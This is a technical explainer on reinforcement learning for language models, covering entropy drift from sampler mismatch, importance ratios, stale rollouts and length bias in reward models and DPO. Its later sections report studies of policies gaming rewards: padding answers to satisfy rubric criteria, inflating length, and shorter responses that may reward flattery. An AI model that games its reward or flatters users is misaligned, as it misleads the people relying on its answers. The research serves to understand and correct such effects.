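$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[c\,\nabla\log\pi(a)] = c\sum_a \nabla\pi(a) = c\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any constant baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged and affects only its noise. If another distribution μ draws the tokens, the terms no longer cancel:

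$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[c\,\nabla\log\pi(a)] = c\sum_a \mu(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = -c\,\nabla\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$$

The last step treats μ as fixed, so only the term $-\sum_a \mu(a)\log\pi(a)$ in the divergence depends on the policy. A positive constant pulls the policy towards the sampler, and a negative one pushes it away.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives the example of a task in which every response receives a reward of 1. The policy has nothing to learn, but it still changes if the responses are sampled from a different distribution. This mismatch also makes the choice of baseline more important. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) describes lowering the baseline as a way to emphasise high-reward responses and raising it as a way to penalise low-reward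 ones.

In the earlier example, tokens A, B and C have logits 2, 1 and 0, so the policy $\pi$ gives them probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. With top-k sampling at $k$ = 2, the sampler's probabilities $\mu$ are 73.1%, 26.9% and 0%. The expected change in the logits is proportional to $c(\mu - \pi)$. At $c$ = 1, this is +0.066 for A, +0.024 for B and −0.090 for C, so C loses probability even though no rollout contains it. At $c$ = −1, all three signs flip and C gains probability.

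The table applies this expected change once, with a step size of 1, for several samplers. The policy's entropy starts at 0.832 nats.

| Sampler | A | B | C | Entropy after c = +1 | Entropy after c = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.805 | 0.860 |
| T = 0.7 | 0.771 | 0.185 | 0.044 | 0.786 | 0.875 |
| T = 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.289 | 0.148 | 0.874 | 0.788 |

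### The sign law

In *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (preprint, October 2026), Wang, Steeves and Liu prove that this pattern is general. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They call a sampler sharper than the policy if the ratio μ/π never falls as tokens become more probable. Top-k, top-p and temperatures below 1 all qualify. For a flatter sampler, such as one at a temperature above 1, the ratio never rises. With a sharper sampler, a positive shift in the advantages lowers entropy and a negative shift raises it. Both effects reverse with a flatter sampler.

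For a small step of size η, the expected change in entropy is

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, c\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \mathbb{E}_\mu[u] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[u], \qquad u_a = \pi(a)\big(\ln\pi(a) + H\big)$$

Here $u_a$ is the rate at which entropy falls as the logit of token $a$ rises. It is positive only for tokens with a probability above $e^{-H}$, which is 0.435 in the example, and only A exceeds that. Truncation shifts sampling towards tokens with a higher average $u$, which makes δ positive (0.028 for top-k here). Every other sharper sampler is a mixture of truncations, so its δ is also positive. The law doesn't apply to a temperature above 1 followed by truncation, where the sign of δ depends on the policy's probabilities.

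The proof assumes small gradient steps and separate logits at every position. Real networks share weights across positions, and the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient, which can flip the sign at individual positions. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the law predicts anything about a trained language model.

### How response length supplies the shift

GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so it might seem that there is no constant shift to worry about. But many implementations average the loss over all the tokens in a group, and a response of 2,000 tokens then counts four times as much as one of 500. The shift that matters is the length-weighted average, which Wang and colleagues call the net advantage:

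$$N = \frac{\sum_i L_i A_i}{\sum_i L_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r, L)}{\bar L}$$

Here $L_i$ is the length of response $i$, $r$ is the reward, and the second form holds when the baseline is the group's average reward. On mathematics problems, long responses fail more often, so the covariance is negative.

Some responses reach the length limit before giving an answer. One common treatment is to fail them, which means giving them a reward of zero and training on them like any other wrong answer. Another is to mask them, which excludes them from the loss. In the version of masking that Wang and colleagues study, their zero reward still counts in the baseline. Suppose a group has correct responses of 500 and 700 tokens, a wrong one of 800, and one cut off at 2,000. The correct responses average 600 tokens. If the cut-off response is failed, the wrong responses in the loss average 1,400 tokens. If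 it is masked, the only wrong response in the loss is the one with 800 tokens.

| Treatment of the cut-off response | Baseline | Advantages | Net advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.50 | +0.50, +0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | −0.20 |
| Mask, with its zero in the baseline | 0.50 | +0.50, +0.50, −0.50 | +0.10 |
| Remove before computing the baseline | 0.67 | +0.33, +0.33, −0.67 | −0.07 |
| Fail, with a length-weighted baseline | 0.30 | +0.70, +0.70, −0.30, −0.30 | 0 |

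Masking a cut-off response makes the net advantage positive because the response lowers the baseline for the others without contributing any tokens with negative advantage. Under top-k or top-p sampling, the sign law then predicts that masking cut-off responses lowers entropy and scoring them as failures raises it.

With a reward model, the shift could be in the opposite direction. If longer responses score higher, the covariance is positive, and a truncated sampler would lower entropy even without masking. The experiments don't test this case.

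### Entropy in the 2B runs

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B for 15 steps on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt. About 30% of responses reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. The truncated sampler applied top-k at 20 and then top-p at 0.95. They measured the policy's entropy on a fixed set of held-out responses. The entropy started at about 0.30 nats, and the table shows its average change per step in thousandths of a nat.

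| Sampler | Mask | Fail, zero net advantage | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | −9.4 | +2.4 | +11.9 |
| T = 0.7 | −13.5 | +4.3 | +20.3 |
| T = 1.2 | +21.5 | −6.6 | −11.6 |
| Exact | −0.4 | −1.0 | −1.1 |

Over 15 steps of truncated sampling, masking long responses lowered entropy by about 0.14 nats, and failing them raised it by about 0.18. With exact sampling, the two rules had almost the same effect. At T = 1.2, masking raised entropy and failing lowered it in all three random seeds, as the law predicts for a flatter sampler. This reversal is the strongest evidence for the explanation, because if masking lowered entropy only because it drops long, uncertain responses from the loss, it should do so at every temperature.

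Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the failing rule and subtracting various multiples of the net advantage from every response in a group. The entropy slope changed in proportion to the amount subtracted under truncated sampling but stayed flat under exact sampling.

The net advantage is less useful for comparing different rules. The straight line from this test predicts about −29 for masking, three times the measured fall. One reason is that masking removes the responses on which the sampler and the policy differ most. A measure that weights each response by its own value of δ did better, correlating at 0.97 with the entropy slope across 35 runs. The size of the effect also depends on the model. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the effects had the same signs, but entropy responded only about an eighth as strongly.

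### Why a zero net advantage isn't enough

A second source of drift remains even when the net advantage is set to zero. Failed responses tend to include positions where the model is less confident, and truncation discards more probability at those positions. The negative advantages of failed responses therefore have a larger effect than the positive advantages of successful ones, even when the two sum to zero.

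This push also reinforces itself, because moving away from a truncated sampler gives more probability to the tokens it discards, which widens the mismatch. In a simplified model with two levels of token probability, the discarded share $x$ grows at a rate proportional to $x^2(1-x)$, so it grows almost four times as fast at 6% as at 3%. A pull towards the sampler slows down as it shrinks $x$.

Runs of 100 steps on the 2B model followed this pattern. With failing, entropy passed 0.5 nats at step 17, and accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to zero by step 50. Zeroing the net advantage delayed the same sharp rise in entropy by 17 or 18 steps, and accuracy reached 55.7% at step 25 before dropping to 23.0% at step 50. When the zero-net rule was used with exact sampling, entropy never rose above its starting value and accuracy ended at 68–71%. Masking was much less harmful than failing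 over this period. Entropy fell to about 0.07 nats, but accuracy still ended at about 65%.

Two changes to the advantages did prevent the explosion. The first replaces the length-weighted baseline with one that also weights each response by δ. The second adds the same constant to every advantage in the batch, recomputed at every step to make the estimated drift zero. They ended at 68.7% and 70.4% respectively, close to the 69.2% of a learner that renormalises its probabilities over the sampled tokens.

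### Accuracy in the 9B runs

The most practically important accuracy results come from MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B. Wang and colleagues took a checkpoint from an earlier run that had 78.7% accuracy on held-out problems and trained it for 10 more steps under different rules. All the rules counted over-length responses as failures and also penalised long completed ones. The figures are averages over four seeds, with accuracy in percent and the change in entropy in nats.

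| Sampler and correction | Held-out problems | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated, uncorrected | 75.3 | 85.0 | 36.9 | +0.215 |
| Truncated, zero net advantage | 83.5 | 92.4 | 48.8 | +0.016 |
| Truncated, renormalised learner | 84.2 | 91.5 | 50.0 | +0.035 |
| Exact, uncorrected | 84.0 | 92.2 | 49.6 | +0.007 |
| Exact, zero net advantage | 84.2 | 91.8 | 50.6 | +0.009 |

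Under truncated sampling, zeroing the net advantage raised held-out accuracy by 8.2 points over the uncorrected rule, and by at least 6 points in every seed. The same change added 0.2 points under exact sampling, so the gain comes from removing the effect of the mismatch rather than from the length-weighted baseline being better in general.

This result does not establish a general gain of eight points. The checkpoint had already gone through 20 steps of uncorrected training with a truncated sampler, so some of the improvement may be recovery from earlier damage. The checkpoint's score of 78.7% is a single measurement with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Ten steps are also too few to show a delayed explosion like the one that followed a zero net advantage in the smaller model.

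### How common the mismatch is

Wang and colleagues also surveyed 123 technical reports and public recipes, setting aside 18 that they had collected specifically from software that truncates the sampling distribution by default. Of the remaining 105, only 55 disclosed how responses were sampled during training. Seven of those 55, or 13%, had an uncorrected mismatch. Five truncated the distribution without correcting for it, and two used a temperature that the learner didn't apply. Another 46 sampled without truncation at a matched temperature.

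Most reports on large models fall into the undisclosed half, so the 13% describes public recipes and may not hold for the large laboratories. Developers often publish a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 20 with a model, but these are usually evaluation settings, and the survey didn't count them as training settings.

Default settings can also introduce a mismatch that nobody chose. The default configuration of ROLL, a training framework, sampled at T = 0.95 with top-p at 0.7 and top-k at 50, while its learner ignored the temperature. In Megatron-LM's reinforcement learning code, the server that generates rollouts appears to fill in a missing top-k value from the model's configuration file, which sets it to 20 for Qwen3.

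### Correcting the learner

The simplest correction for temperature is to divide the learner's logits by the same $T$, as Ziegler and colleagues in effect did. The counterpart for truncation is to renormalise the learner over the set $S$ of tokens that the sampler kept:

$$\log\pi_S(a) = \log\pi(a) - \log\pi(S)$$

In the three-token example, the learner's probabilities become 73.1% and 26.9%, the same as the sampler's, and the constant drops out again. The trainer needs the set of tokens the sampler kept at each position. It can store this set or recompute it from the learner's logits, though the recomputed set can differ slightly because of small numerical differences. In the runs by Wang and colleagues, about 0.06% of sampled tokens fell outside the recomputed set.

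A learner that renormalises over the kept tokens optimises the truncated policy, just as one that applies the temperature optimises the tempered policy. Its gradient doesn't act directly on the logits of discarded tokens, so the finished model may behave worse if users sample from it without truncation. The 9B evaluations all used the truncated sampler, so they don't show whether this happens.

Score centring, from Marek and Ryabinin, handles a wider range of mismatches. It replaces the gradient for each sampled token with

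$$\nabla\log\pi(a) - \sum_v \mu(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v)$$

By construction, this expression averages to zero under any sampler that generates the responses. For a truncated sampler, it is identical to renormalising. Computing the sum requires the sampler's whole next-token distribution, which would take about 20 terabytes to store for a batch of 1,024 long rollouts. Marek and Ryabinin therefore keep only the 128 most probable tokens and fill in the rest from the learner. In their tests, this worked as well as the full version.

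Their main concern is numerical precision. Rollout software often runs a compressed copy of the model, and the small errors this introduces build up. The learner drifts towards the compressed copy, the next copy includes that drift, and the cycle repeats. Supervised training on another model's text is stable despite a far larger mismatch, and they attribute this to the lack of such feedback, because the teacher model stays fixed. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics, even an uncorrected learner trained stably when the sampler used 8-bit floating-point numbers. Under the most severe compression, training accuracy ended at 30% with score centring, 12% with capped importance ratios and below 5% with every other method. They chose a severe mismatch as a stand-in for long training under a milder one.

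### Importance ratios

Importance ratios leave the learner's distribution alone and multiply each token's contribution by π(a)/μ(a). For a temperature mismatch they are exact, because

$$\sum_a \mu(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)}\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = 0$$

At T = 0.7 in the three-token example, the ratios are 0.86 for A, 1.32 for B and 2.03 for C. The higher ratios for B and C compensate for how rarely the sampler draws them.

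Importance ratios cannot correct for truncation because no weight can compensate for a token that never appears. Under top-k, the ratio is 0.91 for both A and B, which is the share of probability that the sampler kept. The push from a constant shift therefore shrinks by 9% but keeps its direction. Real samplers discard much less probability, so the ratios change the push even less. The next table shows how much of the difference in entropy slope between masking and failing remained in the 2B runs, ignoring its sign.

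| Learner | Sampler | Difference remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the sampling temperature | T = 0.7 | 2% |
| Renormalised over the kept tokens | Truncated | 4% |
| Exact importance ratio for each token | Truncated | 98% |
| The same ratios in the clipped objective | Truncated | 103% |

The clipped ratio in PPO and GRPO does not correct for sampling from a different distribution. If the learner computes both probabilities in the ratio, it starts at 1 regardless of how the sampler drew the tokens. Under truncation, making four clipped updates per batch instead of one multiplied the difference by about seven.

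Even for temperature, the method is not exact in practice, because rare tokens can have very large ratios and most implementations cap them. Capping the ratios at 1.2 in the T = 0.7 example leaves 38% of the push on A. Han and Hu (2026) prove in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that with capped ratios, adding a constant to the reward generally changes the expected gradient again. Subtracting the group's average reward removes this effect if one ratio covers the whole response, but generally not if each token has its own ratio, in which case the gradient also needs score centring.

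The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so a 1% error in the same direction on every token grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Han and Hu point out that a few rollouts can then dominate the batch.

The ratio also depends on recording the probabilities used for sampling. By default, vLLM, a common engine for generating rollouts, returns probabilities computed before it applies temperature or truncation, so a ratio based on them doesn't correct for either.

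### Stale rollouts

Generating rollouts is slow, so large training systems often keep sampling with old weights while the learner updates the policy. This creates a mismatch even if the temperatures agree and nothing is truncated. The mismatch can raise or lower entropy, because the sampler is a past version of the policy and may be sharper or flatter than the current one. In a small simulation by Wang and colleagues, clipped importance ratios removed the drift from stale weights but not the drift from truncation.

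In *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, Pan (2026) tested how long the sampler can go without new weights. Pan trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and capped token-level importance ratios at 2. When the sampler received new weights every 96 steps, three runs at temperature 1 ended at about 86% accuracy. With updates every 192 steps, three runs reached about 81%, collapsed around step 190, just before the update, and ended at 61%, 59% and 47%.

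Lowering the sampler's temperature to 0.8 while keeping the learner's at 1 prevented the collapse. The ratios used the tempered sampler's probabilities, and all three runs ended at 85–86%. A lower learning rate also prevented the collapse, but the best one tested finished 3.4 points lower on average.

This appears to contradict the on-policy Skywork and AceReason experiments, in which 0.6 was the worst temperature tested. Pan also cites an on-policy study in which training at 0.6 soon became unstable, while training at 1.2 was slower but more stable.

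Both findings can hold because low and high temperatures cause different problems. Sampling at a low temperature produces similar rollouts, which give the learner little to compare. A high temperature draws more unlikely tokens, and their probabilities can change by a much larger factor as the learner is updated. If the sampler gives a token 95%, the learner can make it at most 1.05 times as likely, but it can make a token at 5% up to 20 times as likely. A ratio capped at 2 corrects fully for the first change, but not for any increase beyond a factor of 2. When the sampler's weights are fresh, there is hardly any change to correct, so the lack of variety is the main problem. As the weights age, the uncorrected change grows and can become the larger problem.

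The measurements support this account. After 110 steps without new weights, the KL divergence between learner and sampler was 0.12–0.13 nats per token at temperature 1 and 0.05–0.06 at 0.8. Sampling below 0.8 reduced variety without reducing the divergence further. Cooling alone wasn't enough, since all three cooled runs without importance ratios collapsed even at the safe interval of 96 steps.

For the 7B model, Pan used two earlier runs to predict that an interval of 144 steps would be too long at temperature 1 but not at 0.8. The prediction held for two seeds over the first 144 steps, and the runs cooled to 0.8 finished at 92% and 93%, against 68% and 81% for the uncooled runs. But one cooled run faltered later, and its average over the last five tests was no better than the uncooled run's. At an interval of 288 steps, no temperature kept the 1.5B model stable. On harder problems at the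 standard learning rate, the mismatch stayed small for 192 steps and cooling made no clear difference.

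## Why reward models and preference data make responses longer

A longer response may be better because it answers more of the question or explains a step that a shorter one skips. It may also score higher only because the reward model gives points for length, which is called length bias. These two effects are hard to separate because extra information takes extra words, and a person who picks one of two responses doesn't say why.

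### A slight preference in the data

Preference datasets favour longer responses only slightly, but reward models trained on them can favour length strongly. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured both in three settings:

| Setting | Prompts | Source of the preferences | Pairs in which the longer response won | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Open-ended questions | Human ratings | 55.7% | 0.72 |
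| Stack | Technical questions | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Conversations | Synthetic pairs from contrasting prompts, such as an instruction to be unhelpful | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The last column compares eight responses to the same prompt. On WebGPT, the reward model scored the preferred response higher in 61.5% of test pairs, only six percentage points better than always picking the longer one.

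Even a slight preference for length can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose a reward model scores two responses only by which is longer. To predict under the Bradley-Terry model that the longer one is preferred 55.7% of the time, it must score that response $\ln(0.557/0.443)$, or 0.23 points, higher. If both responses are equally likely under the reference model, the optimal policy at β = 0.04, the value Singhal and colleagues used, makes the longer one about 300 times as likely as the other.

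Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap between the two responses in each training pair over several passes through the data to see why the reward models relied so heavily on length. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero. Where it was large, the model had mostly scored the longer response higher, even when the preference label favored the shorter one. Length seems to be one of the few patterns that a reward model can learn easily from noisy comparisons. Whether the model favors longer or shorter responses depends on the quality being compared. A reward model trained on harmlessness gave somewhat lower scores to longer responses, perhaps because a brief refusal is usually harmless, and PPO with that model didn't lengthen responses.

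In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found the same bias in a reward model trained on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. To reduce it, they trained a large and a small reward model together and combined their outputs. The small model receives noisy input, so it can learn little beyond crude features such as length. When the small model already accounts for a preference, training pushes the large model less towards learning the same feature. Only the large model scores rollouts, and its scores varied much less with length.

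The bias toward length isn't necessarily linear. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the same Anthropic data, where the longer response wins 58% of test pairs. They found that reward rose steadily with length for short responses, then flattened, and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. A fixed deduction per token would therefore correct too little at one end or too much at the other. They fit a curve to the relationship and train the reward model to be uncorrelated with it. This lowers accuracy on pairs in which the longer response won and raises it on the rest. Overall accuracy can be expected to drop slightly, because a model that stops favoring length loses an advantage on 58% of the pairs.

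### Comparing responses of equal length

Singhal and colleagues then used the three reward models to train Llama-7B policies with PPO. Reward rose in all three settings, and the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

"A Long Way to Go" measured how much of the reward gain came from length by sorting responses from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing rewards within each band. Only 2% of the gain remained at equal length on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Stack's share may have been higher because its responses started close to the 256-token limit and had little room to grow.

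On WebGPT and Stack, response lengths before and after PPO barely overlapped, which left few responses to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, whose lengths overlapped more. The shares were 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so the main finding held.

The method attributes any gain that comes with a longer answer to length. If a longer answer scores higher because it contains a second useful reason, that gain still counts as a shift between bands. The 2% figure therefore means that almost none of the policy's improvement came without longer answers, not that the other 98% was padding.

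### A reward for length alone

The most striking experiment removed the reward model. The policy instead earned

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

where $L$ is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is 1 at the target length and falls as the response gets shorter or longer. The table shows average lengths in tokens and how often a set of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred each policy's response to the SFT model's.

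| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| PPO with the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| The same without a KL penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight SFT responses | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

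Training with a reward based only on length worked about as well as training with a reward model fitted to thousands of preference comparisons. Annotators may also be biased towards length, which could explain part of this result. It can't explain all of it, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight SFT responses was longer than the length-trained policy's response but won much less often.

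Training for length must therefore have changed something else about the text. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty was responsible. Repeating the same phrase would take the policy far from its reference, so adding description may have been the way to lengthen responses with the smallest penalty. Without the penalty, responses on WebGPT and RLCD became even longer, but they lost half their advantage over the SFT model on WebGPT and nearly all of it on RLCD. The experiment shows that these win rates can rise without any learned preference for content, but no people judged the responses, so we don't know how much readers would have valued the extra description.

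### What the KL penalty charges for length

The KL penalty adds up over tokens, but a longer response can still have a higher total reward. Suppose the policy departs from its reference by 0.02 nats per token and β is 0.05. The penalty is then 0.2 points of reward for a response of 200 tokens and 0.4 for one of 400. Doubling the length raises the total reward whenever the reward model scores the longer response more than 0.2 points higher.

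That price applies only if the added text departs from the reference as much as the rest. A policy can also write more of the long responses that the reference model already produces. Suppose reference lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation $s$ of 50, and the reward model gives $k$ = 0.001 points per token regardless of content. Reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ moves the average length by

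$$\frac{k\,s^2}{\beta}$$

which is 50 tokens at β = 0.05. The shift takes only 0.5 nats, costing 0.025 points for a gain of 0.05. Tripling β would cut the shift to about 17 tokens, but would also hold back every other change that the reward model encourages.

Singhal and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12. The increase in length over the SFT model fell from 130 tokens to 20 on WebGPT, but only from 54 to 47 on Stack, and it rose slightly on RLCD. In all three settings, simulated annotators chose the policies trained with the stronger penalty over those trained with the weaker one only 43–45% of the time.

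Other changes to PPO also had mixed results. Penalizing length directly and leaving long rollouts out of the updates each prevented the reward from improving in two of the three settings. Rescaling the reward by its recent mean and standard deviation shortened responses in all three settings, but its win rates against standard PPO were 49%, 46% and 41%. Responses remained longer than the SFT model's in every successful run.

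Changing the preference data had more effect, at least on Stack. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, for any given difference in length, the longer response was preferred half the time. The Stack reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on it beat standard PPO 57% of the time, and its responses averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training. So a reward model can learn something useful besides length. On WebGPT, however, the reward model trained on balanced data was barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length stayed at 0.62.

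### How DPO acquires the bias

DPO has no separate reward model, but its implicit reward, β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, is also a sum over tokens. Suppose the preferred response has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02 nats. The log-ratios are then 6 and 2 nats. At β = 0.1, the predicted probability of the preference is 60%, even though the policy has learned nothing about what makes one response better. The same change lowers this probability when the rejected response is longer, but that is less common in most preference data.

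Training on the pairs also changes when the policy stops. When the rejected response is shorter, DPO lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token where that response ended and raises the probability of the preferred response's tokens beyond that point. The sharp fall in the end-of-sequence token's probability at small β, described earlier, is consistent with this. In the three settings of Singhal and colleagues, DPO raised the average response length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

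Length normalisation divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. In the example, both responses then score 0.02 nats per token and the false preference disappears. SamPO, a DPO variant from 2024, also corrects for the number of tokens in the two sums. Park and colleagues (2024) instead add a length term to DPO's objective. If that term subtracts α per token, solving for the reward as before adds α times the difference in length, $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$, to the margin inside the sigmoid. With α = 0.001 and a preferred response 200 tokens longer, the predicted preference starts at 55% instead of 50%. The policy has less to learn from the pair because length already explains part of the preference.

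None of these corrections changes the labels. If people chose responses because they were long, DPO can still learn to imitate the lists, caveats and summaries that made them long, even with a per-token average.

### Length growth with newer rewards

Reward models have improved since 2023, but training on them can still make responses much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode off, on prompts from a chat comparison site and scored the rollouts with a recent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, and average lengths in tokens.

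| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Qwen3-4B length | Qwen3-8B score | Qwen3-8B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 1,139 | 77.2 | 1,171 |
| GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 90.6 | 2,343 |
| GRPO with rescaled reward | 85.9 | 1,377 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of both models' responses. The rescaled reward kept the gain in score with little or no growth, so most of the extra text wasn't needed for that gain. It divides each reward according to the response's length $\ell$ relative to the group average $\bar\ell$:

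$$\hat R = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

With α = 0.33, the value Li and colleagues chose, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. The extra length lowers a reward of 0.9 by 0.13 points, but a reward of 0.2 by only 0.03. Subtracting a fixed amount per token would lower both rewards equally, which lets a bad response gain reward simply by being short. When Li and colleagues tested subtracting a length penalty, responses shortened rapidly and task performance got worse at every strength they tried. Division requires a reward that is never negative, because dividing a negative reward by a larger number raises it. The reward in these runs is never negative because Li and colleagues subtract the score of a reference response from the raw score, then pass the result through a sigmoid to make training more stable.

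The doubling is surprising because newer reward models don't always score longer responses higher. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of similar length, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 480 words. An older reward model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did so less often, and sometimes scored the short incorrect answer above the padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data designed to remove the bias towards length.

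The Skywork model that Li and colleagues used is among those that overcorrected. Yet across a broader benchmark its rewards still had a positive correlation with length, at 0.27. A penalty for padding in mathematics therefore doesn't rule out a bonus for length in conversation. (GRPO's loss formula can also affect length, so the reward model may not be the only cause of the doubling.)

Responses can also grow longer in rubric-based training, where a verifier model checks each response against a list of weighted criteria for its prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. Criteria that required something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that checked whether claims were true or something was absent carried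 only 8.6%. Adding a sentence can therefore meet another criterion with little risk of lowering the reward.

After training with the rubric, responses were much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Even with an accurate verifier, three frontier models judging without the rubric chose the original model's medical answers on 78.4% of prompts. With the rubric, they chose the trained model's answers on 85.8%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with different weights, so the link between the rubric's structure and the longer answers is a correlation.

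### Correcting the judge

If the judge also favours length, a raw win rate can't show whether training helped. Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, address this with a regression on the judge's verdicts. In simplified notation, the probability that a model's response beats the baseline's is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b\tanh(\Delta L/s) + c_x\big)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta L$ is the difference in length, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $c_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences in length have little more effect than large ones. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta L$ set to zero.

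Suppose a model has no general advantage, so $a$ and $c_x$ are zero, but its responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and $b$ is 0.8. It wins 65% of comparisons, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

Correcting for length with a regression makes padding an ineffective way to raise a model's ranking, but the corrected score is an estimate of how the judge would have rated responses that were never generated. If a model's extra length consists of useful explanation, the correction may remove part of the credit for it. It also adjusts only the evaluation score, so a policy trained on a length-biased reward will still write long responses.

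### Shorter responses with other faults

A successful length correction can make a policy worse in another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four random seeds at each strength.

| Measure | No length penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
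|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the length penalty, training left confidence and accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that removing one bias from a reward pushes the policy towards another. Reward models tend to give lower scores to responses that express doubt. Fein and colleagues found that adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Because such phrases also make responses longer, a length penalty further encourages the policy to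 leave them out.

Accuracy may instead have fallen because the penalty removed tokens that helped the model work out the answer. The rise in confidence is better evidence for substitution. The experiment used one small model and a fixed penalty per token, so it doesn't show that the rescaled reward of Li and colleagues has the same side effect. Their chat scores can't rule it out either, because they don't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

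Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every response in the set is known. In their proof, the same corrected reward succeeds with one reference model and fails with another, because the optimal policy depends on both the reward and the reference model. Testing a correction therefore requires responses from the trained policy and measurements of features other than length. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to confirm success by this standard.

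In a test on a fixed set of AlpacaEval responses, one published correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all responses were pooled. This result can mislead because some questions need longer answers than others, and training compares responses to the same question. Among responses to the same question, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before.

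The main objection to removing length from the reward entirely is that length carries some information about quality, which would also be lost. The correction may even favour a worse answer. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a preference for brevity could reward flattery, although the length penalty in their training runs had no clear effect on flattery.

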